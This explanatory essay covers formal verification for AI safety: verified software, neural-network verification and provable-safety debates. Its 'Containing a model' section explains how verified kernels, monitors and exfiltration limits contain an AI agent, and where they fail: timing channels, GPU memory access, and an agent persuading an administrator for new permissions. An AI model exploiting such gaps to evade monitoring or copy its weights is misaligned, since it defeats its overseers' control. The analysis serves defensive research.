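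Much of the difficulty comes from code that the program's author never sees. Before the first line of a C program runs, glibc sets up memory and chooses the fastest version of various routines for the processor. This startup work involves about ten times as many distinct instructions on x86 as the equivalent on RISC-V with musl. For example, a routine glibc calls to compare two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version for Zellic's processor, while the RISC-V version has 14 instructions and four jumps.

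The theorem covers every run, from the moment Linux starts the program to the moment it exits. If the program reaches its own code, it ends in a specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but restricts what it can output if that happens.

The theorem also holds only if the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine, the program's requests to Linux for memory all succeed, and nothing outside the program interferes with it. The model of x86 covers only programs that do one thing at a time and contain their own copy of glibc, whereas most real programs share one copy. A server for an AI model meets neither restriction, since it handles many requests at once and uses dozens of shared libraries.

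In September 2026, researchers at MIT published a Rocq proof that goes further in some of these respects, but for simpler software. It is about xv6, a small operating system for teaching, running on a RISC-V computer with eight processor cores. The proof covers every order in which the cores might act, devices that write to memory while programs are running, and power failures at any moment. It is about the compiled code, so it holds even if the software that compiled xv6 has bugs.

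### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Verified programs sometimes fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that let groups of servers keep data consistent even when some servers break down, all with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

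They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from false assumptions about what surrounded the protocols, mostly where verified code met unverified code. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists the kinds of things each system relied on: an operating system to send messages, tools to run the verification, and a specification that might guarantee too little or too much. For instance, a proof might assume that the operating system can send a message of any length. If the operating system rejects long messages, the servers can lose data even though every step of the proof is valid.

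*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports a similar result. Claude attacked a compression library written and verified in Lean, without being told that it was verified. The test's 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code. Claude did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One allowed an attacker to stop the program from working, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

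Customers can easily overestimate how much of a product its proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified software. Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, points out that an earlier verified library, used in Firefox and Linux, had also benefited from code review and extensive testing. Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) examines a bug in a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Two companies had announced the verification of the system's core components in Lean, but Gunton explains that this work established strong properties only for certain parts.

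In the 2017 study, in the compression library and in CompCert, people looked hard for errors in the verified parts and found none. The remaining bugs were in parts that the teams had chosen not to verify or lacked the resources to verify, so these cases don't show that proofs fail to prevent bugs.

### Whether AI moves the edge

AI-written proofs make it practical to verify more of the software. The 2009 proof of seL4 stopped at the C code. The proofs about the 123 libraries start from compiled instructions, and Zellic's proof also includes the standard library. A team repeating the work on distributed servers today could probably verify much of the message-handling code where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

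Each extension needs a model of whatever the verified code runs on. For proofs about compiled programs, this is a formal description of what each processor instruction does, and an error in it could affect every theorem that uses it. Leip argues that such a model only has to be checked once, because the same model serves for many programs. People can also test it by running instructions on a real processor and comparing the results. Lean's presentation mentions a second model of x86 called Kraken, and comparing the two would be another way to find mistakes.

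A proof about software ultimately relies on a description of the hardware, and physical hardware does not always match that description. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory locations so rapidly that bits in neighbouring locations change. A theorem that memory changes only when a program writes to it is then false of that machine. Once engineers know about such an effect, agents can write a model that includes it, but agents can't derive an unknown physical effect from the existing model.

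A proof also doesn't show that its specification is right, and using AI doesn't change that by itself. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an example in which Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes, some for errors that occur only when parallel tasks run in a particular order. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct, because the AI also decided what to prove and how to describe the code.

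That description can differ from the code that people run. Antithesis, a company that sells testing software, makes this point about Raft, a widely used method for keeping servers in agreement. Raft has a formal specification, but it covers only the core of the method, and programmers write each implementation separately. Proofs about compiled code avoid the problem of separately written implementations because they are about the exact instructions that the processor runs.

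Size is another limit. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats verifying widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines as a fairly safe investment, and verifying programs with over a million lines as a high-risk one. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. At seL4's rate of 11 work-years for 7,500 lines, verifying one million lines by hand would have taken nearly 1,500 work-years. The paper also warns that organizations may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

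### Containing a model

A company can get a useful guarantee by verifying only a small program between an AI model and whatever the company wants to protect, such as the customers' backups in the earlier example. seL4's *Verification* recommends the kernel for this purpose, so that critical applications can run alongside untrusted programs.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent and the program that monitors it on the same computer. Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a *capability*, a token that the kernel issues and programs cannot forge. If the agent's compartment has no capability for the monitor's memory, and no way to obtain one, the access-control theorem guarantees that the agent cannot change the monitor. The theorem covers every sequence of instructions the agent could run, so the guarantee holds however good the agent is at hacking, as long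 as the assumptions about the hardware and the initial set-up are true.

The same approach can protect a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. A company could store them where only one program can read them, and send everything that leaves the computers through a verified program that counts bytes and enforces a daily limit. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, copying them out would take about 1,000 days. The counting program does not have to recognize weights, even encrypted ones, so it is short and easy to specify. But the limit would not protect a password, which fits into a few bytes. It is also too low for the main service of a company with millions of customers, which sends out far more text than that. It is more practical for internal research systems.

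Verified code can also ensure that an agent can't bypass its monitor. Engineers might prove that the log always contains the monitor's approval of an action before the agent carries it out. They would have to specify that each approval counts only once, or the agent could get permission for one payment and make it a thousand times. They could also prove that the agent stops if the monitor crashes. Both properties are about the order of events inside a computer, so proving them doesn't require a theory of the agent's goals.

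Existing proofs do not cover the computers that run large models. seL4 controls ordinary processors, while a frontier model runs on thousands of GPUs with their own internal software and large driver programs. A GPU can often read and write main memory directly, so additional hardware has to restrict its access, and the proof must describe that hardware too. Programs can also leak information through timing, because one program can send a message by varying its speed, which another program on the same processor can measure. The seL4 proof about secrecy does not cover such signals.

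Containment also depends on people keeping the configuration that was proved safe. If an administrator gives the agent a new capability, the proof for the old configuration no longer covers the system. seL4 will enforce the new permissions as reliably as the old ones, even if the agent persuaded the administrator to grant them.

An agent can cause harm by using a permission, even if the software enforces that permission perfectly. For example, an agent that a company allows to pay invoices may pay a fraudulent one. The payment satisfies the access rules because the agent had permission, the amount was within its limit, and the log contains an approval. Software can check these conditions because they are facts about the computer, but whether the invoice is genuine depends on whether someone delivered the goods.

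The company can have the monitor look for fraud by reading invoices and judging whether they are suspicious, but such a monitor is usually a neural network itself. The proof then guarantees that the monitor sees every payment before it goes out, but does not establish how often its judgement is right.

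## Proofs about trained neural networks

A company that uses a neural network to spot fraudulent invoices will want a guarantee about which invoices the network flags, as well as about the code around it. A proof assistant can in principle handle such a claim, because the network computes its outputs by arithmetic on known numbers. But the network has too many possible inputs to check one at a time, and the numbers that training produces are hard to reason about.

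### Robustness and how to prove it

Researchers most often verify a property called *local robustness*. A network is robust at an input x₀ within distance ε if it gives the same answer for every input whose numbers each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. For example, x₀ might be a photograph that the network correctly labels as a cat. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, and a typical ε is 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People can hardly see such a change, but an attacker can often find one that makes an ordinary network label the cat as a dog.

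Even if values change only in whole steps, each could take five levels, so the number of possible images has over 2,000 digits. Verifiers therefore calculate the range of possible outputs over the whole region at once. Most of the networks they handle are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, is always 0. Interval arithmetic, which Flyspeck also used, bounds each term separately. Each ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds on the difference are 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but far too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x.

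Straight lines give better bounds because they keep x in the formula. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least x/2. So f(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½, and by symmetry it is at least −½. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, but ½ gives the best result here. The leading verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

One can get the exact answer by treating each combination of on and off units as a separate case. If x is at least 0, both units are on and f(x) = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both are off and f(x) = 0 − 0 = 0. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But n units can need up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

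Verifiers usually need to check far fewer cases. In a small region, many units stay on or off for every input, and the bounds often settle a case before all its units are fixed. The usual method, *branch and bound*, calculates bounds, splits the problem on one unit if the bounds are too wide, and repeats this for each half.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed in July 2026 and that the main part had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimized linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 tasks (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding an input that violates it in 1,182.

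The 2025 winner, an earlier version of the same tool, settled 2,575 tasks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition's main part has since grown from 16 sets of tasks to 24, so the two totals don't measure progress. A set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions gives a better sign of it. When researchers first verified these networks, some tasks took days and some never finished, whereas the competition now allows under two minutes for each task.

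AI has also made verifiers quicker to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the programming tool Claude Code to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It settled 3,108 tasks, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which draws on a long series of research papers.

The competition's networks are small by current standards:

| Network | Learned numbers | Inputs that can vary | Property |
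|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | same label for reworded sentences |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | robustness within 1/255 |
| Image classifier for 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | robustness |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | robustness when one pixel, several or all of them change |

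VGG16 was also the largest network in 2025. Its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, so the network's size alone gives little idea of how hard they are. Difficulty also depends on how many inputs vary. If a verifier halves the range of each input, it gets 32 smaller regions with five inputs and 2³⁰⁷² with 3,072.

These proofs are cheap, and nobody has to write them by hand. A tool that used all the time allowed on all 3,373 tasks would run for 132 hours. At a guessed price of $3 an hour for a suitable machine, that would cost about $400.

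Verifiers work best on networks trained to be verifiable, but this training makes the networks less accurate, which is the larger drawback for the developer. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for the 2026 competition. One labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly and is provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 on 66.0 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 95 per cent of the same images correctly. Another of the six, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels 57.2 per cent correctly and is provably robust on 35.5 per cent.

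A wider version of the first network is more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the verifier proved it robust on only 60.3 per cent of the images. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.3 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the narrower network. If both networks were robust on all the images the verifier left undecided, the wider one would reach 74.6 per cent and the narrower one 72.6. The wider network may therefore be more robust, and a developer who chose the network with the higher proven percentage might pick the less robust one.

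### How far to trust a verifier

Anyone can confirm a violation that a verifier reports by running the network on the offending input. But users have to trust the verifier's code when it reports that no violation exists, because the competition does not require a proof that an independent program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. In 2026, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and the winner gave one.

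Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas networks run in floating-point arithmetic. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. For 2026, the competition's organizers fixed one reference computer set-up and one version of the software for checking counterexamples. This makes the results reproducible, but a company that runs the network on different chips could still get a different answer when an input is very close to the boundary. PyRAT, one of the tools, accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. A full proof would also need formal definitions of machine-learning code, which researchers have only started to write.

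A developer who wants a proof assistant to check the calculations has to choose between faster checks and less software to trust. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) runs the largest calculations of its Lean algebra proof outside the kernel, so readers must also trust Lean's compiler and interpreter. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) instead has the kernel check interval arithmetic for 314 inequalities. This is safer, but a single network can need far more arithmetic. Formally checking Flyspeck's inequalities took about 500 times as long as checking them with an ordinary program. If the same factor applied to the 132 hours of VNN-COMP, the checks would take 66,000 hours.

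### Language models

Language models are *transformers*, networks whose central operation is *attention*. For each word, attention takes a weighted average of information from the text so far, with weights calculated from the words themselves. A verifier therefore has to bound products of two uncertain factors. Suppose two weights each lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and always add up to 1, and both multiply the value 10. The average is exactly 10, but bounding the two products separately gives a range from 8 to 12. This imprecision accumulates from layer to layer. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) are recent attempts at tighter bounds.

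The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two and three layers. The α,β-CROWN team kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced a standard operation with one that is easier to verify. These models label only about 60 per cent of images correctly. Some of the competition's image generators also contain transformers and have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary.

A small change is also harder to define for text, because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The competition's sentence classifier avoids this problem by working with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent sentences. One of its datasets tests whether the classifier recognizes when a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, calculated the embeddings, and found the smallest box that contains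 them all. The verifier then has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This proof covers the 4,000 numbers of the classifier but not the much larger language model that produced the embeddings. The guarantee also doesn't apply to any wording whose embedding falls outside the box.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works with a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It replaces one mechanism inside the model with a short program and adjusts the model so that its other parts cannot bypass the program. The resulting "quote circuit" has only three connections. Among other things, the paper proves that this circuit behaves like the program on 1,280 specified prompts. The paper states that this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are over 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts.

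### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Another limitation of local robustness proofs is that each covers only the neighbourhood of a single input, so even a million of them leave out nearly all the inputs a network could receive. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved how often a network is right over all its possible inputs. To do this, they first worked out how the network does its task, a kind of research called *mechanistic interpretability*.

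Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and different random starting values. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. Trying all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, is feasible and proves the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

The researchers found that all the networks use much the same method. Attention gives each number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. If the four numbers are 10, 20, 50 and 51, for example, then 51 gets about three quarters of the weight and 50 gets nearly all the rest. Another part of the network copies to the output whatever receives attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

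Each of these facts makes a shorter proof possible. Because the order has so little effect, the proof can assume the worst order instead of trying them all. Gross and colleagues also show that it is enough to consider simplified inputs that contain at most three different numbers. They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use the explanation of the network to different degrees. These are four of them, with averages over the 151 networks:

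| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Treat the parts of the network separately | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the simple pattern within each part | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second, but its bound is another 25 points lower because the simple pattern does not describe the network exactly. All four percentages are valid lower bounds for the same networks. In general, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding, and that a more accurate explanation gave a better bound for a given proof length.

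The differences between a network and its explanation are the main obstacle to using this method on larger networks. Suppose the right answer leads the others by 50 points, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 1. If the terms are unrelated, their total will usually be around 10 and the network will almost never make a mistake. But unless someone shows that the terms can't all push the wrong way, a proof has to allow for a loss of 100 points, which is enough to overturn the answer, so the proof fails. In a deep network, later layers can also magnify an error. If each of ten layers could double it, the allowance for a single error would grow about a thousandfold. Gross and colleagues call these errors *compounding structureless errors* and found that they weakened the shortest proofs even for a network with one layer.

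*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses the method and two later papers that use it. It treats such proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations. If someone claims to understand a network, one can test the claim by asking for a short proof of a strong bound. The test works even if the proof isn't good enough for a safety guarantee. AI agents may be able to take over much of the search for explanations, as they have taken over the writing of proofs, but they will still have to assume the worst about any part of a network that has no simple explanation.

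### What a large calculation can prove

Brute-force calculation can prove a statement over a large range if the computation required grows slowly enough. The Riemann hypothesis allows an unusually direct comparison between calculation and a full proof, because in November 2026 people proved it in Lean both up to a limit, by calculation, and in full. The calculation confirms that every non-trivial zero of ζ with an imaginary part, or *height*, between 0 and 10⁸ has real part ½. According to project figures quoted in a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, the code has 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and took over 240,000 processor-hours to compile on a supercomputer.

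There are about 248 million zeros up to that height, so the project used roughly one line and 3.5 seconds of processor time for each. Ordinary programs had already checked far more zeros. *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²* (Platt and Trudgian, 2020) used interval arithmetic to check about 12 trillion, reportedly in 7.5 million processor-hours. That is about 0.002 seconds per zero, so Lean took some 1,600 times as long. At 3.5 seconds per zero, reaching the same height in Lean would take about 12 billion processor-hours, and the true figure would be higher because each zero takes more work as the height increases.

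Alpöge's full proof, which he released a week after that post, covers infinitely many zeros in 17 million lines. That is about a quarter of the code in the finite check, and the shortened version has only 76,000 lines. No matter how long the calculation ran, it would establish nothing about zeros it hadn't reached. But people knew how to do the calculation long before anyone knew how to prove the hypothesis, and they could predict roughly how much work it would take.

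Brute-force checking scales much worse for neural networks than for the zeros of ζ. Doubling the height only slightly more than doubles the number of zeros, whereas in the task of finding the largest number, each extra number in the input multiplies the possible inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest they could feasibly check in full. By their formula for how the work grows, inputs of ten numbers would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or more than 700 years at a million billion operations a second. The second proof in the table would still be easy to run, because its number of cases grows more slowly with the length of the input.

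### Which properties have a short proof

The shortest proofs, such as a proof that a separate program blocks the deletion of backups, don't depend on the learned numbers. Developers can also build a property into the network's design. For example, some VNN-COMP tasks involve networks that estimate how many results a database search will return, and require that a larger input give a larger estimate. In a network made of ReLU units, this always holds if none of the weights is negative, because no step can then turn an increase into a decrease. A program can check for negative weights by reading through them once. The restriction may make the estimates less accurate, since the network can no longer learn patterns that involve subtracting one quantity from another.

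A short proof may also exist because the network has learned a simple method, as with the network that finds the largest of four numbers. But a network can also behave well only because thousands of small effects happen to cancel on every input that matters, and then the only available proof may be to check each case. If a network has memorized a million unrelated facts, and each has one fixed question, a proof that it answers correctly can simply run it a million times. The proof becomes much harder if the claim covers every way of asking each question.

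For some networks, there may be no short proof of a true claim by any method. One set of VNN-COMP tasks is based on logic puzzles in which the goal is to set up to 100 variables to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. Edoardo Manino, who designed the tasks, turned each puzzle into a small network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A single input is enough to show that a solution exists, but to show that none exists, the verifier has to rule out every possible input. Most computer scientists believe that some unsolvable puzzles have no short proof that they are unsolvable, and the corresponding networks would have no short proof either.

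These puzzles are artificial, and networks trained on real tasks may have more structure. Nobody knows how much of a large language model's behaviour has a short explanation.

### After retraining

Retraining a network makes its robustness proofs out of date, but a developer can replace them by running the verifier again. This needs computing but no new human work, unlike the changes to seL4, some of which took a year or more of proof repairs. The result may differ, however. An image that the verifier settled in ten seconds for the old network might exceed the time limit for the new one.

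Some methods can extend a proof to an updated network. A verifier can treat the learned numbers as uncertain, as it does the inputs, and prove a property for every network within a certain distance of the current one. The tool NNV supports such changes to the weights. The proof would then already cover a small update, though allowing for larger changes loosens the bounds. A verifier can also compare the old and new networks directly, which the competition's new format for writing properties makes possible. Suppose the old network's score for the right label always leads by at least 3 points in some region, and a verifier proves that no score in the new network differs from the old one by more than 1. The right label could then lose 1 point while another gains 1, so it still leads by at least 1.

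Compact proofs are designed to be reusable after a network is retrained. Each has a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that for any network of the given design, whatever its learned numbers, the calculation gives a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. Only the calculation has to be repeated for a new network. Gross and colleagues ran the same procedures on all 151 networks, and the bound from the second proof in the table was typically within one percentage point of its average. That proof's calculation takes 34 million operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

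Those networks all had the same design, learned the same simple task and used the same method. Another round of training might change how a large model does part of its work. The old procedure would still return a valid bound, but perhaps a much lower one. If the proven accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 60, the developer could not tell from the proof whether the new model was worse, or was just as good but worked in a way that the old explanation no longer described. To find out, the developer would have to test the model and look for a new explanation, and decide whether to release the model in the meantime.

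## Proofs about what an AI system does in the world

A proof about a network can show that it never recommends more than a certain dose of a drug, but not that the dose is safe for the person taking it, which also depends on the person's weight, kidneys and other medicines. The most ambitious proposals for provable safety call for proofs that the probability of harm in the world stays below a stated limit. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether this is possible, and cheap AI-written proofs have settled only part of the argument.

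### The claim and its dependence on the model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version of the claim. A *policy*, π, is a rule that chooses an AI system's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. The world model, M, takes the current state of the world and an action, and gives the probabilities of what happens next. A verifier, V, examines policies and accepts some of them. Slightly simplified, the goal is to prove:

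```
for every policy π:  if V accepts π, then P_M(harm | π) ≤ δ
```

`P_M` is the probability calculated within M, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Where people are unsure of a probability, M can include a range of values for it, and the probability of harm must be at most δ for every value in that range.

Suppose an AI system controls drug pumps in a hospital, and someone proves that each patient's risk of an overdose is at most one in a million per day. The model assumes that the pumps' flow sensors always work. In reality, a sensor fails on one day in 1,000, and one failure in ten leads to an overdose. The true risk is then up to

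0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the proved limit. A stronger proof, with a limit of one in a billion, would leave the true risk at about one in 10,000. Adding sensor failures to M would correct the error, and AI could probably redo the proof cheaply. But someone first has to realize that sensors fail, and measure how often.

A capable AI system may also run into such errors more often than chance would suggest. If M wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as safe and the system compares a million plans, about 100 dangerous plans will pass the check. If these look cheaper or faster because M leaves out whatever makes them dangerous, the system may well choose one. Testing M on ordinary plans would then greatly underestimate how often it is wrong about the plans the system carries out.

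### The case for provable safety

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest case for such guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, so a proof would still hold as AI became more capable. They also want machines to check proofs before acting. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread it with drones. Under their plan, the design software would produce only designs proved safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. They would first protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the GPUs that run advanced AI.

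Tegmark and Omohundro consider large neural networks too messy to verify easily, so the plan does not rely on proofs about them. They would use networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then have AI turn these into ordinary programs with proofs. People would still decide what the programs must do. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs could compete with neural networks at the tasks networks do best. If they can't, companies will want to keep using the networks.

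Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They point out that a model can include its own uncertainty, though the guarantee is then weaker where knowledge is poor. They also note that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down in a world model lets a regulator challenge them.

Their most interesting argument is that an AI system would need to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan. They reason that if AI can be that powerful, people should also be able to build accurate enough models. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan that could cause harm. The system's knowledge might also be spread through a network in a form that nobody can turn into a readable model. The argument also doesn't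 cover the many accidents that can happen without a clever plan.

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes 14 projects that would help show what is feasible. They include a formal model of mechanical engineering, a library of reusable safety specifications, and sensors that reveal tampering. One project is to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. This is a good test because a lock is far simpler than a hospital and its purpose is easy to state. Even so, the proof would need a model of every tool a burglar might use, how far the metal bends, and how much each lock differs from the design. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 that, by the end of 2026, either nobody would have attempted the lock project or the attempt would have failed.

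### The physical world as an obstacle

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that physical machines match those symbols only approximately. His main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer.

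Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure to software. If perfect software simply removed that share, the failure rate would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. That would be a valuable improvement, but it would be far from a proof that the lander will arrive safely.

Living things are much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. A simulation also needs data about its starting state. Scientists at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain, which took 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take more than a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect theory of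 physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

But many useful guarantees don't need such a simulation. One reader of Dickson's post pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof could show that it never makes anything on the list. The proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

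Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine is the one the proof describes. A factory might have made a faulty part, or someone might have added a backdoor. People who use a chatbot over the internet can check even less, since they cannot see which system is answering. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

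Hatfield-Dodds makes a related criticism of world models: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it wouldn't. But with a formal model, unlike such a list, software can work out what happens when several faults occur together, including combinations that no one thought to discuss.

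### Omohundro's reply

In an exchange with Dickson and other readers, Omohundro replied that people already build reliable things without simulating every atom. Engineers design bridges using tested rules about structures and materials. Someone could write those rules in Lean, and AI could then prove that a new design follows them.

Omohundro also pointed out that one can often prove a limit on what a physical system does without calculating its whole future. Take a weight of mass m that moves without friction on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the centre and v its speed, its energy is

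E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

and this never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of the centre for ever. Another participant doubted that anything so neat exists for a complex network. Omohundro agreed that it is hard to predict what an intelligent system will do in detail, but thought that people could still place limits on it and prove that it stays within them.

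A stronger objection to the bridge example was that design rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfies every written rule and fails anyway. An AI that searches among a million plans could choose such a design without any wish to cause harm, if the flawed designs were cheaper.

Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, but saw this as the main reason to want proofs. Test results predict how often a system will fail only if people use it much as the testers did, and attackers look for inputs that the testers missed. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every attack available to a specified kind of adversary. But if the specification leaves out something a real adversary can do, the proof does not cover that attack.

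During the exchange, Omohundro described more modest goals than the 2023 paper suggests. He mainly wanted mundane protections, such as machines that obey only digitally signed instructions and hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it. He did not expect that proofs would soon determine which DNA sequences are safe or how cars should drive through cities. He wrote that proofs could not prevent physical failures in general, but could limit their likelihood and the damage they do.

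### What cheaper proofs have changed

Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. AI has since formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so this forecast was, if anything, too cautious. The shortage of people who can write proofs is now a much weaker objection. Most of Dickson's objections didn't depend on that shortage, and he had already accepted in 2024 that AI would help with theorem proving.

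| Objection | Main obstacle | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs take too much expert labour | cost of proofs | much weaker |
| If proofs about drones were practical, someone would have written them | partly the cost of proofs | somewhat weaker |
| Large networks are too big to verify | size of the calculation | little changed |
| Bodies, minds and societies are too complex to model | modelling | little changed |
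| Nobody can collect the data a model needs | measurement | little changed |
| The proof may describe a different machine | inspection | little changed |

In his argument about drones, Dickson takes the absence of such proofs as a sign that they are impractical, because they would be very valuable. In 2024, one could reply that they were missing only because they took too much work to write. If that was the main obstacle, proofs about physical machines should soon follow the ones that Claude wrote about 123 software libraries. If hardly any have appeared after several years in which proofs take little work to write, Dickson's explanation will look much more likely. It is too early to tell, because the software proofs came out only in October 2026.

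Dickson also predicted that major help from AI would arrive only with superintelligence, if at all, but it arrived sooner for writing proofs. AI can also speed up modelling, but only the parts that consist of reading, calculating and writing. An agent could write a model of a drug pump in an afternoon, but measuring how often the sensors fail requires testing many of them over a long time. Some models, such as a description of a processor, can be tested quickly against the real thing, while the long-term effects of a drug take years to observe.

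There may also be limits that neither labour nor data can remove. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* describes a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Most computer scientists think none exists. But a developer doesn't need to solve every case and can instead design systems to be easy to verify, as Omohundro said in reply to a similar argument about software.

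Tegmark's own work has moved towards software, where people can describe a program's surroundings much more exactly. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports on AI that writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. His team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

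### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

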